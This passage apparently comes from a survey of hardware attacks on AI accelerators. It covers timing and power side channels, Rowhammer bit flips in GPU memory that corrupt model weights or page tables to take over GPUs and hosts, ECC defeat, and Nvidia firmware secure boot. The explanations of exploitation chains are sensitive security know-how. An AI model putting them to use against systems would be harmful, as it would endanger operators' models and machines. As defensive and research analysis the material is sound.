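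*GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) found that one AMX multiplication takes about 50 clock cycles if the unit has just been used, and about 600, 6,000, 9,000 and finally 20,000 cycles after progressively longer pauses. Intel had not documented these delays. A program can therefore time its own multiplication, without a probe or special privileges, to learn whether another program on the same core has used AMX recently.

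The researchers, most of them also at North Carolina State, used this to find out whether a particular example had been in a model's training data. Some networks skip their remaining layers once their confidence in an answer is high enough, and confidence tends to be higher for examples from the training data. The attack detects the skipped layers as reduced use of AMX. It was 99.72% accurate on an image classifier of this kind and 81% accurate on a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. A mixture-of-experts model sends each input to only some of its specialised parts, called experts. The attack also identified the chosen expert every time, relying on different choices producing different amounts of work.

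GATEBLEED reveals a model's decisions but not its weights or the text it processes. A model that does the same work for every input would leak much less. However, the attacker does not always need to share a core with the victim. The transformer's total response time differed by about 500,000 cycles (about 0.2 milliseconds at 2.5 GHz) between examples it had trained on and new ones. The researchers argue that a remote attacker could detect this difference by sending queries and timing the answers.

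Intel confirmed the findings, and in June 2024 the server manufacturer Lenovo released a firmware update against the most serious variants. The researchers' preferred defence is to power AMX off whenever the core switches programs, which would increase power consumption by 2% to 12%.

Co-tenants can measure power directly on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits customers configure themselves. In *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs*, Etim, Erol and Szefer (2026) built sensors from the attacker's share of an FPGA and reconstructed colour images that another tenant's accelerator was processing. The victim ran only the first layer of a network, and an image-generating model supplied some of the detail in the pictures. GPU customers cannot build such sensors, but *Energon* (2025) describes classifiers that used GPUs' power consumption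 and temperature to recognise families of language models with 95% accuracy and families of vision models with about 91%.

### Other accelerators

Researchers have demonstrated both kinds of software attack, on shared caches and on shared queues, against Apple's chips. The CPU and GPU on these chips share a cache, and *SLAC* (2026) describes how an ordinary CPU program can monitor it to recover the prompts and answers of a language model running on the GPU. No one has recovered this much across the partitions of an Nvidia GPU. The Apple Neural Engine, a separate AI accelerator, leaks much less. According to *Apple Neural Engine* (2026), a small calculation on the M1 chip takes 153 microseconds when the engine is otherwise idle and about 355 when another program is using it. An attacker can therefore tell when the other program is using the engine, but learns nothing about its data.

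Kurian and colleagues also list earlier attacks on Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2 (a USB accelerator), NVDLA (an accelerator design published by Nvidia), and an AMD accelerator for FPGAs. The attack on the AMD accelerator recovered the weights of a network's first two layers.

All of these targets are small compared with the chips that train the largest models. Searches of the preprint server arXiv in December 2026 found no demonstrated side-channel attack on Google's cloud TPUs, Amazon's Trainium or Inferentia, AMD's Instinct or Huawei's Ascend. *Ascend-CC* (2024) proposes adding confidential computing to Ascend as a defence.

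These accelerators are harder to study than Nvidia's, but not necessarily safer. Most researchers can only rent a cloud TPU or a Trainium chip, so they can't put a probe on one. AMD and Huawei sell theirs, but the chips are expensive, and researchers have years of experience with Nvidia's software.

### From edge devices to data centres

*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists Trainium2 at about 1,300 trillion 8-bit operations per second, over 300 times the Edge TPU's speed, and about 500 watts. An H100 has 132 SMs, while the Jetson Nano has one. More circuits working at once create more noise, and the calculation an attacker wants to measure may move around the chip.

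*BarraCUDA* predicts that its attack would work on data-centre GPUs but take more effort, because the attacker would have to locate all the SMs and might need several probes. One result supports this prediction, as the attack needed only 500,000 traces per weight when the Orin Nano processed 16 images at a time, compared with 300,000 for one image. But the Orin Nano can run only a limited number of threads at once, so the result is weak evidence about a chip with over a hundred SMs. Cooling is another obstacle, since removing the heatsink to fit a probe can make even a desktop GPU overheat and shut down.

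The *Kraken* experiments on a desktop card, the RTX 4090, come closest to testing a data-centre GPU. The researchers placed an antenna a metre away, behind glass, and recorded 2 million traces of Llama 3.2 1B. They assumed that the attacker already knew seven neighbouring weights and had to find the eighth from 5,106 possible values. In three such tests, the correct value ranked first, fifth and twelfth. The antenna therefore picks up information about the weights, but the researchers say that exploiting it is not yet practical, and metal shielding would block it. The recordings also clearly showed how many tokens the model had generated. An attacker could probably learn the token count from a data-centre GPU too, although neighbouring GPUs might mask the signal.

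GATEBLEED already applies to data centres, because AMX is in server CPUs. Cloud companies often reserve whole cores for each customer, which would stop the version of the attack that needs a shared core but not the remote version. Kalyanapu and colleagues suggest that other power-managed hardware, including the Tensor Cores in GPUs, might leak in the same way, but they tested only AMX.

Pankner and colleagues regard physical attacks as infeasible in data centres. This is reasonable for outsiders and co-tenants, who can't get near the machine, but not for its owner. The owner can read the weights from an ordinary server's memory, so it needs a probe only when a feature such as Nvidia's GPU confidential computing prevents this. Encrypting data sent to the GPU would not stop the attack, because the SMs have to calculate with unencrypted numbers. None of these studies tested a GPU with confidential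 computing switched on.

An owner might also prefer to attack the identity key that the GPU uses for attestation. Extracting the weights of a billion-parameter model means repeating the analysis a billion times, while a key has only a few hundred or a few thousand bits. Researchers also originally developed these methods to extract keys. None of the studies tried to extract an identity key from a GPU or other AI accelerator.

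## Rowhammer on GPU memory

Unlike side channels, which only let an attacker learn about other customers' data, Rowhammer lets a program change data it has no permission to write, by reading its own memory very fast. For the chatbot company, this is mainly a threat to integrity, since a co-tenant could corrupt the model's weights. In 2026, three teams showed that Rowhammer also threatens confidentiality, because one well-placed bit flip can give an attacker access to all of the GPU's memory and sometimes the host's.

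### How reading memory can change it

DRAM chips arrange their cells in rows and group the rows into banks. The RTX A6000, the card used in most of this research, has 48 GB of GDDR6 memory in 384 banks, each with about 65,000 rows of 2 KB. To read a row, a bank first has to activate it, which means copying the whole row into a buffer, and it has to close that row before activating another.

The charge in each cell leaks, so the memory regularly refreshes every row by reading its contents and writing them back. In GDDR6 this happens at least once every 32 milliseconds. Activating a row slightly disturbs the rows next to it and makes their cells leak faster. This is normally harmless because the next refresh restores the charge in time. But if a program activates a row many thousands of times between two refreshes, a weak cell nearby can change its value, and the next refresh then writes the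 wrong value back.

Rowhammer has become easier as manufacturers have packed cells more densely. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites tests in which the first bits flipped after 139,000 activations in DDR3 memory, 10,000 in DDR4 and 4,800 in LPDDR4, a low-power type.

Manufacturers responded with target row refresh (TRR), a defence inside the memory chip. TRR detects rows that a program activates unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. But it can track only a limited number of rows at once, so an attacker can activate decoy rows to keep TRR from detecting the ones used in the attack. Researchers defeated TRR on DDR4 memory this way in 2020.

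Rowhammer flips are repeatable because they occur in weak cells, which result from tiny differences in manufacturing. Accidental flips, such as those caused by cosmic rays, can happen anywhere, so they are unpredictable and rarely hit anything important. With Rowhammer, an attacker can search their own memory for weak cells, release the piece of memory that contains one, and get the system to store something valuable there. Researchers call this memory massaging, and it works best when the system allocates memory in a predictable way.

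### Why GPUs looked like a hard target

By 2025 researchers had been attacking CPU memory with Rowhammer for more than a decade, but nobody had used it to flip a bit in the memory of a separate graphics card. One reason was that an attacker has to activate different rows in the same bank, and Nvidia does not publish how addresses map to banks and rows. Researchers with administrator rights can work out this mapping on a CPU by looking up physical addresses, but even administrators cannot see physical addresses on Nvidia's GPUs.

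GPUs also seemed too slow for Rowhammer. A read from GPU memory takes about 300 nanoseconds, compared with about 60 on a CPU, so a single thread can make only about 100,000 activations in 32 milliseconds. If the attacker has to divide these among 20 rows to get past TRR, each row receives about 5,000, and flipping a bit in modern memory usually takes at least 10,000 to 20,000. The A6000 leaves even less time, because it refreshes each row about every 23 milliseconds. Manufacturers had also not disclosed GDDR6's defences, and there was no open equipment for testing the memory.

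### GPUHammer

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, at the University of Toronto, presented GPUHammer at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They found rows in the same bank by timing pairs of reads across nearly the whole memory and grouping the addresses that slowed each other down. Reading from two rows in one bank takes longer than reading from two different banks, because the bank has to close one row before it can activate the other.

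The delay was hard to see at first because the memory chips sit at different distances from the processor, so even single reads took between 280 and 370 nanoseconds. When the researchers compared only addresses with similar read times, the slow pairs stood out. After four hours per bank, they had a table matching addresses to rows, though they never learned the formula behind it.

The researchers used the GPU's parallelism to activate memory rows fast enough. While one warp waits for memory, other warps can send requests. This raised the rate to about 620,000 activations in 32 milliseconds, close to the most the memory allows. The weakest cells on the card flipped after about 12,300 activations.

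The researchers tested each of four banks, which together hold about 1% of the card's memory, for 30 hours. They found eight bit flips, with at least one in each bank. They found none on an A100, a data-centre GPU with HBM2e memory, or on a laptop RTX 3080 with GDDR6. The laptop's memory chips may need more activations before their bits flip. The A100's memory may have a different defence, and it also corrects single flipped bits by itself, so the researchers may have missed some flips.

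They then used the weak cells of the A6000 to attack five well-known image-recognition networks. The attacker and the victim shared the GPU by time-slicing, with error-correcting code (ECC) switched off. The researchers assumed that the victim's software used the RAPIDS Memory Manager, which reuses freed memory immediately. The attacker could therefore free memory containing a weak cell just before the victim loaded its weights, and some of the weights would land there. Nvidia's standard allocator waits longer before reusing memory, and the researchers did not try the attack on it.

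### What one flip does to a weight

The networks stored each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number, which has one sign bit (s), five exponent bits (E) and ten fraction bits (M). For ordinary values, the number is

value = (−1)ˢ × 2^(E − 15) × (1 + M/1024)

For example, a weight of 0.03125 is 2⁻⁵, so its exponent bits hold the number 10, or 01010 in binary. If the first of these bits flips from 0 to 1, the exponent bits become 11010, or 26, and the weight becomes 2¹¹, or 2,048. That is 65,536 times its original value. Trained weights usually lie between −1 and 1, and every number in that range has a 0 in this position, so almost any weight is vulnerable to this flip.

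A neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the products. Suppose it has 1,000 inputs of about 1, each with a weight of 0.03125. The correct sum is about 31, but the corrupted weight alone adds 2,048, so the neuron's output now depends almost entirely on one input. The error then passes into every later layer. Flipping the last fraction bit would change the weight only from 0.03125 to about 0.03128.

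In the experiments, flips in the top exponent bit did far more damage than flips in fraction bits. Two flips landed on the top exponent bit. One reduced the accuracy of the ResNet50 network from 80.26% to 0.08%, and the other to 0.02%. Random guessing would score about 0.1%, because the test has 1,000 categories. Two other flips landed on fraction bits, and neither reduced any network's accuracy by more than 0.08 percentage points.

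These are the worst results from 50 attempts per network, with a different weight stored in the memory containing the weak cell each time. With one of the flips, eight attempts were enough for the networks to lose more than 99% of their accuracy on average.

The attack did not work on 32-bit weights because none of the flips lined up with the top exponent bit. Many language models use bfloat16, which is a different 16-bit format from the one tested but has its top exponent bit in the same position. A flip there would multiply a typical weight by 2¹²⁸.

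GPUHammer showed that a co-tenant could sabotage a model, but not that they could steal one. A chatbot that suddenly produces nonsense is easy to notice, and the company can repair it by reloading the weights.

### More cards and more flips

Three papers at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026 went further. In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues first investigated how common the problem is. They produced more bit flips by hammering several banks at once and by activating the rows on both sides of a weak cell. The second technique was difficult because rows with neighbouring addresses are often not physical neighbours, so they had to infer the physical layout from which rows caused which flips.

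On the same four banks of one RTX A6000, their method produced 379 flips and the GPUHammer method produced 11. The 379 flips average about 95 per bank, although the paper's abstract gives 129. The researchers then tested more widely and flipped bits on 16 of 17 RTX A6000s, but on none of eight RTX 6000 Ada cards, which belong to the next generation. They did not determine why the newer cards had no flips, because the memory's details are proprietary.

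Rates varied widely among the 16 A6000s, from 233 to 4,051 bit flips per gigabyte. These figures are extrapolated from small samples. Each six-hour test produced between 7 and 123 flips, which means it covered only about 20 to 30 MB of the card's 48 GB. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but GPUHammer's single card was clearly not an anomaly.

Wan, Guo and colleagues, in *GeForge*, found over 1,100 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a common desktop gaming card. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) puts the number at 1,171, with another 202 on a second card. The team also removed a practical weakness of GPUHammer, whose table of rows becomes useless if a change of operating system, driver or CPU shifts the physical addresses. GeForge identifies a page by the parts of the L2 cache it occupies, which depend on its physical address, so the attacker can find the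 rows again while the attack is running. This method builds on Invalidate+Compare, the cache attack from Clemson.

In GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues hammered six banks of one RTX A6000 and found 34 bit flips. The totals in these papers are weak evidence of which method is best, because the teams hammered different amounts of memory on different cards. The three teams focused more on what an attacker could do with a single flip.

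### From one bit to the whole GPU

All three teams independently attacked the GPU's page tables. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar had already suggested this target because the GPU keeps page tables in the same DRAM as users' data.

If one bit of the page number in a table entry flips, the entry points to a different page, a power-of-two number of pages away. The attacker arranges for that page to hold another of their own page tables, since reading an arbitrary page would rarely be useful. Their program can then edit this table as if it were ordinary data. By writing a new page number into it, the program can reach any page in the GPU's memory without flipping another bit.

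A flip is suitable only if it changes the page number by enough to reach a different 2 MB block of memory. Nine of the 34 flips in GPUBreach met this condition, and they moved the destination by between 16 MB and 32 GB. Hu and colleagues could use 9.2% of their flips.

The driver normally keeps page tables away from users' data. Hu and colleagues measured a gap of about 270 MB between the two, far too wide for Rowhammer to cross. But the region for page tables is limited in size, and when it is full the driver places new tables among ordinary data. All three teams made the driver create enough page tables to fill the region.

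In GPUBreach, the attacker also needs to know when the driver is about to create a new table, and learns this from a side channel. When GPU memory is nearly full, creating a table forces the driver to move other data to the host, and the next memory access takes noticeably longer. Finding each usable flip took about three hours, and the attack then took 17 seconds on average.

GeForge applies the same idea one level higher. It corrupts a page directory entry, which points to a whole page table, so that the entry points to a fake table the attacker has written.

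Rowhammer can let an attacker steal a chatbot company's model, which is much worse for the company than a broken model. In GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues copied a language model's weights from another program's memory. They could read 2 MB in 0.1 to 0.3 milliseconds, so copying a model with a billion 16-bit weights should take less than a second. Copying it through the PAGE404 covert channel would take more than three weeks.

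Short-lived secrets were harder to recover. An encryption key from Nvidia's cuPQC library stayed in GPU memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds, and the attack recovered it in 44 of 1,000 key exchanges. Since a server may exchange keys many times a day, an attacker could keep trying until the attack succeeded.

The researchers also disabled one instruction in cuBLAS, Nvidia's library for matrix calculations. This reduced the accuracy of five image-recognition networks from 57–80% to about 0.1% and changed their speed by less than 7%. They call this stealthier than corrupting weights, because checking the weights would find nothing wrong and users cannot inspect code in GPU memory. The attack hides the cause of the errors, but anyone who looked at the answers would still notice that they were wrong.

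### Reaching the host

An attacker who can edit page table entries can also change the flag that shows whether a page is in the GPU's memory or the host's. The effect depends on whether an IOMMU restricts the GPU's access to host memory.

Without an IOMMU, the attacker can read and write all of the host's memory and so take over the machine. Hu and colleagues gained this access in an average of 63.2 seconds over 100 trials. Wan and colleagues also reached host memory and gained root privileges, which give full control of the operating system, but only with the IOMMU off. *New Rowhammer attacks give complete control of machines running Nvidia GPUs* (2026) reports that *GDDRHammer* has the same limitation and that the default BIOS settings leave the IOMMU disabled.

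GPUBreach takes over the host even when the IOMMU is on. The IOMMU blocks the GPU from nearly all host memory, but the GPU can still reach some driver data, including the buffers it uses to exchange messages with the driver. Normally only trusted parts of the GPU write to these buffers, so Nvidia's driver accepts much of their contents without checking them. An attacker who controls the GPU's page tables can write false messages there.

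One kind of message includes its own length. The driver copies that much data into a fixed-size buffer without checking that it fits, so a false length makes the driver overwrite its own data next to the buffer. Some of this data determines where in memory the driver writes next. By choosing the new values, the attacker can make the driver change a value anywhere in the operating system's kernel, including the record of the attacker's own privileges. The driver makes this change with its own full rights, so the IOMMU does not prevent it.

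GPUBreach needs software flaws as well as Rowhammer to reach the host. The researchers found dozens of places where the GPU driver uses data from the GPU without checking it. They confirmed that the attack works on a wide range of driver versions, and repeated it on an L4 server GPU and a laptop RTX 3080, where they simulated the bit flip because they couldn't produce a real one. They also assumed that the attacker already knew the operating system kernel's location in memory, which requires a separate side channel to learn.

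All three attacks can reach the host, but only GPUBreach can do so past an IOMMU. Press accounts have confused these differences. For example, The Hacker News' *New GPUBreach Attack Enables Full CPU* (2026) says GPUBreach stands apart because it gives the attacker full control of the CPU side. But the GDDRHammer and GeForge teams' *GPU Memory Exploits* demonstrates GeForge opening a root shell, a command line with full control.

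These attacks are also a danger on unshared machines. Any program that can run code on a vulnerable GPU could use them to take over the computer, even without special privileges.

### Which GPUs are at risk

The evidence for real bit flips comes from Ampere cards with GDDR6. None of the four papers reports a flip in HBM, the memory in the GPUs that train the largest models. The GDDRHammer and GeForge teams say the A100 and H100 are not currently vulnerable, probably because their memory chips correct single flipped bits.

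HBM is still susceptible to Rowhammer. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar cite laboratory tests in which bits in HBM2 chips flipped after about 20,000 activations. Nvidia's security notice suggests that GPUs from Ampere to Blackwell, including Hopper, may be affected. An attacker would need to flip several bits close together, which the chips' built-in error correction may be unable to repair.

MIG and confidential computing might help, but nobody has tested them against the newer attacks. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar argued that both would stop GPUHammer because they keep different customers' data out of the same bank. That argument may not apply to attacks on page tables, where attackers flip bits in their own tables and don't need another customer's data nearby. The GPUBreach paper lists its effect under both features as unknown.

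The four attacks also assume that ECC is off, although *GPUThor* (2026) has since described Rowhammer attacks on GPUs with ECC. Lin and colleagues report in GPUBreach that two cloud companies rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. The chatbot company could easily rent such a card without knowing that ECC is off.

Nvidia could make the attacks harder by changing only the driver so that it never places page tables near users' data. The separation would have to follow the physical layout of the rows, since Hu and colleagues found that rows can disturb others whose addresses are some distance away. Checking every message from the GPU would stop GPUBreach from taking over the host, but the attacker would still control the GPU's memory.

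Neither change would stop the bits from flipping, which requires better defences in the memory itself, such as counting activations for every row instead of only a few. The GDDR6 standard already includes a command called refresh management, which gives the memory extra time to protect rows during heavy use. But the command helps only if manufacturers implement it, and Hu and colleagues note that CPUs with DDR5 memory don't use the equivalent command.

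## Error correction as a defence, and its defeat

After GPUHammer appeared in July 2025, Nvidia advised owners of affected cards to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits alongside the data so that it can repair small errors. ECC stopped every published Rowhammer attack on GPUs until August 2026. *GPUThor*, a paper for the ACM CCS security conference by the Toronto group behind GPUHammer, then showed that harder hammering produces errors that ECC cannot repair.

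### Correcting one flip and detecting two

The ECC on Nvidia's workstation cards uses a single-error-correcting, double-error-detecting (SECDED) code, which is meant to correct any single flipped bit in a small block of data and detect any two. It stores each block as a codeword, which is the data plus check bits calculated from it. Any two valid codewords differ in at least four positions, a number known as the code's minimum distance.

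After one flip, the stored word differs from the original codeword in one bit and from every other codeword in at least three, so the hardware can safely restore the original. After two flips, other codewords may be as close as the original, so the hardware detects an error but cannot determine which bits to repair. After three flips, a different codeword may be only one bit away, in which case the hardware changes the data to a wrong value.

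The extended Hamming (8,4) code, which stores four data bits in eight, is small enough to work through by hand. The data go in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7. The other four positions hold check bits, which make the number of 1s even in each of these groups:

- check A: positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- check B: positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- check C: positions 4, 5, 6 and 7
- overall check: all eight positions

The data 1011 therefore become the codeword 01100110. When the overall check fails, the hardware treats the error as a single flipped bit. It finds that bit's position by adding 1 if check A fails, 2 if B fails and 4 if C fails. A total of zero means position 8.

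| Flipped positions | Stored word | Failed checks | What the hardware does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 01101110 | A, C, overall | Flips position 1 + 4 = 5 back and correctly reads 1011 |
| 5 and 6 | 01101010 | A, B | Reports an error it cannot correct |
| 5, 6 and 7 | 01101000 | C, overall | Flips position 4, giving 01111000, and wrongly reads 1100 |

With two flips, the overall check passes because the number of 1s is even again, but other checks fail. Four different pairs of flips would produce this result, so the hardware cannot determine which bits flipped. With three flips, the hardware's attempted correction adds a fourth error, and the new word passes every check.

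### Why the 2025 advice was sound

Nvidia's GPUs appear to store 2 bytes of check bits for every 32 bytes of data. This takes up 6.25% of the memory, or 3 GB on a 48 GB card, and slows programs by up to 10%.

In return, ECC made the early attacks harmless, because they produced so few flips. To get past the code, an attacker needs at least two weak cells in the same block, which is probably 16 bytes long. If n flips fall at random among N blocks, the expected number of pairs in the same block is about

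n² / (2N)

A gigabyte contains about 67 million blocks. At GPUHammer's rate of 16 flips per gigabyte, an attacker would expect to find about two pairs of flips in the same block in a million gigabytes. GDDRHammer's average of 758 flips per gigabyte gives one pair in about 230 GB, almost five times the memory of an RTX A6000. The worst card in that study had 4,051 flips per gigabyte, or one pair in about 8 GB, but searching that much memory would have taken months. The number of pairs grows with the square of the flip rate, so an attack that produces 100 times as many flips produces 10,000 times as many pairs.

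### Hammering harder

Earlier attacks activated their decoy rows about as often as the rows adjacent to the weak cell, so they spent most of their activations on decoys. Attackers on CPUs had solved this problem years before by activating the adjacent rows more often. This is difficult on GPUs because the memory controller merges many repeated requests for a row into a single activation. The researchers worked out which requests it merges. They also found that TRR, the memory's built-in defence, probably acts only once in about 72 refresh intervals, not in every one, as earlier attackers had assumed. GPUThor could therefore activate the adjacent rows up to 110,000 times between refreshes, 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer.

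The researchers tested four Ampere workstation cards with GDDR6 memory and hammered four banks on each for 24 hours per bank. ECC was off for all the results in this table. A double or triple flip means two or three flipped bits in the same 16 bytes.

| Card | Flips per GB | Double flips | Triple flips | Time to take control with GPUHammer's method | Time to take control with GPUThor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
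| RTX A4000 | 72,768 | 13 | 0 | 6.9 hours | 1.2 minutes |
| RTX A4500 | 75,024 | 15 | 0 | 4.1 hours | 1.2 minutes |
| RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 306 | 2 | 6.9 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 53 | 0 | 21.9 hours | 1.1 minutes |

The GPUThor paper's headline claim of 23,500 times more flips compares its result on an A5000 with GPUHammer's original result on an A6000. When the researchers ran both methods on the same card, GPUThor produced between 143 times (on the A5000) and 2,602 times (on the A6000) as many flips as GPUHammer. That is still enough to refute the argument that double flips are too rare to matter. The formula predicts about 266 double flips in the tested part of the A5000's memory and 49 in the A6000's, close to the 306 and 53 the researchers found.

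The time to take control includes finding a usable bit flip and using it to corrupt a page table, as in GPUBreach. On the A6000, finding the flip took about 20 hours with the older method and 0.3 minutes with GPUThor. Corrupting the page table took about 0.3 minutes with either method.

### Attacks with ECC on

The researchers could test GPUThor with ECC enabled only on the A6000 in their own laboratory, because they rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that did not let customers enable it. If the chatbot company rented one of those cards from the same provider, it could not follow Nvidia's advice to enable ECC.

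In four banks of the A6000, the researchers caused 94 errors that the ECC detected but could not correct. They also caused one triple flip that the ECC silently miscorrected, creating a fourth wrong bit, as in the (8,4) example.

The researchers concluded from these errors that Nvidia's undisclosed code uses 8 check bits for each 16 bytes (128 bits) of data. That cannot be exactly right if the code detects every double flip, because a SECDED code with r check bits can be at most 2^(r − 1) bits long, including the check bits. With 8 check bits, the limit is 128 bits, but Nvidia's codewords would have 136. Either the code misses some double flips or Nvidia arranges the check bits differently. The researchers report no double flip that escaped detection.

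On these cards, an uncorrectable error stops every program on the GPU, which then needs a reset. The researchers caused about one such error per hour. If a cloud company took 18 minutes to restore the machine each time, the attack would keep it out of service for about five and a half hours a day. The GPU also replaces the damaged row with a spare, but each bank has only eight spares. After nine errors in one bank, which took less than 18 hours, the card flagged itself as defective. The researchers warn that dishonest owners could use this to claim free replacements.

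An attacker can also take over the host, but only if the IOMMU is off. After detecting an error, the GPU and its driver take about 10 milliseconds to stop the running programs. Until then, those programs can use the corrupted data, including page tables. The researchers gained root privileges on the host in under a millisecond and kept them after the GPU crashed. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were suitable for this attack.

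The silently miscorrected flip was more dangerous because nothing crashed, so the researchers could continue with the GPUBreach attack on the driver, which takes over the host even with the IOMMU on. Such flips should be rare. Extending the calculation above to three flips predicts only about three such cases in the A6000's whole memory, so the researchers were probably lucky to find one when they searched only four of its 384 banks. The A5000 should have many more.

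ECC still makes the attack much slower. The researchers needed about four days to find suitable flips without crashing the GPU, and then up to two minutes to take control, compared with 1.1 minutes in total when ECC was off. They assumed the attacker had sole use of the GPU, so they did not show that a co-tenant could carry out the attack. Administrators have time to notice a jump in corrected errors, although the GPU's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

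Some press accounts mix up these results. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) wrongly reports that the 387 double flips and two triple flips occurred with ECC on, and that takeover worked on all four cards with ECC on. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) gets the ECC settings right but reports one uncorrectable error every two hours, based on 11 errors in a single bank, while the conference paper's rate of one per hour is an average over four banks.

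### Which memory is vulnerable

The researchers also found no flips when they hammered 1 GB of memory on each of several other GPUs, including a laptop RTX 3080, the A10 and L4 server cards, the desktop RTX 4090 and newer Ada-generation workstation cards. The A10 result is surprising because that card has the same processor design and type of memory as the A6000. OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for research, had mentioned the A10 in its security warning because the card uses GDDR6. The type of memory alone evidently does not determine whether a card is vulnerable. The researchers suggest that the other cards may have a different version of TRR.

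There is less evidence on HBM. GPUThor caused no flips on an A30, which has HBM2. According to CyberInsider (2026), Nvidia says that tests on HBM2e found none either. The Next Web says the same of GDDR7, but GPUThor's list of tested cards includes none with GDDR7 or the HBM3 used in the H100. GDDR7 and HBM3 both correct some errors inside the memory chips. This makes flips harder for an attacker to see, but researchers have flipped bits in DDR5 memory with the same kind of protection.

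The Next Web also treats whether the takeover works on the A100 as an open question. According to *GPUThor*, the A100 can limit the damage from an uncorrectable error to the program that caused it, which would make it harder for an attacker to crash other customers' programs. But its ECC is also SECDED and could miscorrect a triple flip. The takeover would therefore be possible if someone could flip three nearby bits in an A100's memory, though nobody has reported flipping even one.

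### Remedies that need new chips

A stronger code could correct more flips. Some servers use a code called Chipkill, which can repair many wrong bits if they all come from the same memory chip. GPUs would need different error-correction circuits for this, and probably more check bits, which would take up more memory and bandwidth.

Other remedies would prevent bit flips. Some GDDR6X chips already use one, refresh management, which may be why GPUThor caused no flips on the RTX 4090. However, the side channels that Nazaraliyev and colleagues found in GDDR memory exploit refresh management.

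Per-row activation counting would deal with decoys more directly. The TRR on the vulnerable cards seems to track only 16 rows at a time. If the memory counted activations for every row, decoys would not work. The weakest cells on the four cards flipped after 12,300 to 15,800 activations, so the memory could refresh a row's neighbours well before that. But the counters have to be inside the memory chips, so a driver update cannot add them. Researchers have not yet measured how much the counters would slow a GPU.

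Owners of existing cards can only make the attack harder. According to OSG's summary, Nvidia's August 2026 guidance recommends combining ECC with the IOMMU, watching for memory errors and unexpected resets, and using data-centre GPUs where security matters most. The IOMMU stops the takeover that relies on detected errors, but not the one that relies on a silent triple flip.

The Next Web reported that the researchers would publish GPUThor's code on 15 November 2026. Searches in early December found no confirmation that they did. Part of the attack was already public, because the researchers had reused the published GPUBreach code to take control after a bit flip.

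## Reverse engineering of GPU firmware and secure boot

GPUBreach, the Rowhammer attack by Lin and colleagues, can give an attacker full control of the host, including the GPU driver. Secure boot should still prevent the attacker from replacing the firmware on the GPU's control processors, because it checks the firmware for Nvidia's signature. It should also stop a dishonest cloud company from installing altered firmware that copies a chatbot's weights. To find out whether secure boot works, researchers have to study code that Nvidia documents poorly and often encrypts.

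Firmware reverse engineering means working out what firmware does without its source code. Researchers take the compiled firmware from a driver package or from the card, disassemble it into readable instructions, and observe how the processor responds to commands. In driver analysis, they study the software on the host, which is easier to obtain and to observe while it runs. In physical attacks, they disturb or probe the chip itself. Researchers often combine these methods. For example, the driver's code shows the order in which firmware starts, and a physical attack may be the only way to read boot code locked inside the chip.

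### Falcon processors

Many of the control processors in Nvidia's GPUs use the Falcon (Fast Logic Controller) design. According to envytools, a community project that documents Nvidia's hardware, Nvidia developed Falcon to control video decoding and later used it wherever a GPU needed a small processor. The GSP and SEC2 are Falcons, and newer Falcons may also include a core that runs RISC-V, an open instruction set. A Falcon does nothing until someone loads code into its memory, so its security depends on who is allowed to load that code.

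The Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* describes three privilege levels. Heavy Secure code can reach almost everything on the chip. The Falcon's boot ROM, a small read-only program built into the chip, checks this code's signature before the code runs. Light Secure code has fewer rights, and Non-secure code has the fewest. Firmware for these two levels is usually signed too, but Heavy Secure code, rather than the boot ROM, checks those signatures.

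The GSP's main program, GSP-RM, is the resource manager. On Ampere it runs as Light Secure code, so even the firmware that manages the whole GPU lacks the chip's highest privileges.

Heavy Secure code is the hardest to study. In *Je Ne Sais Quoi*, hexkyz and SciresM (2021) examined a Falcon processor in the Nintendo Switch and found that the host can't read its memory once it enters Heavy Secure mode. Researchers can see the code being loaded and the effects it has, but they can't follow it while it runs.

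Older Falcons accepted unsigned code. In *Understanding The Security of Discrete GPUs* (2017), Zhu, Kim and colleagues exploited this on a Tesla C2075, a Fermi-generation card. They assumed an attacker who could briefly load code into the host's operating system and used that access to alter the firmware of the Falcon that switches the GPU between programs. An ordinary program could then trigger the hidden code, which raised a program's privileges by writing to the host's memory. The researchers found no trace of the code in the host's memory or the GPU's main memory. They carried out the full attack only with firmware from an open-source driver. With Nvidia's own firmware, they showed only that they could insert simple code.

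Nvidia began requiring signed firmware with the Maxwell generation, and Zhu and colleagues expected this to complicate or prevent their attack. Arm's Mali GPUs, which are common in phones, do not verify the control-processor firmware they load from the host, according to *FAARM* (2025).

### From power-on to GSP-RM

An Ampere GPU starts in several stages, with the driver coordinating the later ones:

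1. After a reset, a Heavy Secure program called FWSEC runs on the GSP. It comes from the VBIOS, the start-up software stored on the card. FWSEC verifies and loads firmware for other control processors, such as the one that manages power, and clears the GPU's memory so that error correction can work.
2. Once the driver has loaded, it runs FWSEC again to set aside a protected region of memory that only Heavy Secure code can access.
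3. The driver loads a program called Booter onto SEC2. SEC2's boot ROM checks Booter's signature and lets it run as Heavy Secure code.
4. Booter checks GSP-RM and starts it on the GSP as Light Secure code.

SEC2 now needs its own everyday firmware, which is also Light Secure, but neither the CPU nor GSP-RM is allowed to load code at that level. The GSP therefore interrupts GSP-RM, briefly runs a Heavy Secure program that loads SEC2's firmware, and then resumes GSP-RM.

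Nvidia simplified the process on Hopper and Blackwell:

1. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) finishes booting from its own ROM before the driver loads.
2. The driver sends the FSP a message with the location of a small program called the FMC, along with its hash (a short digital fingerprint), its signature and a public key for checking the signature.
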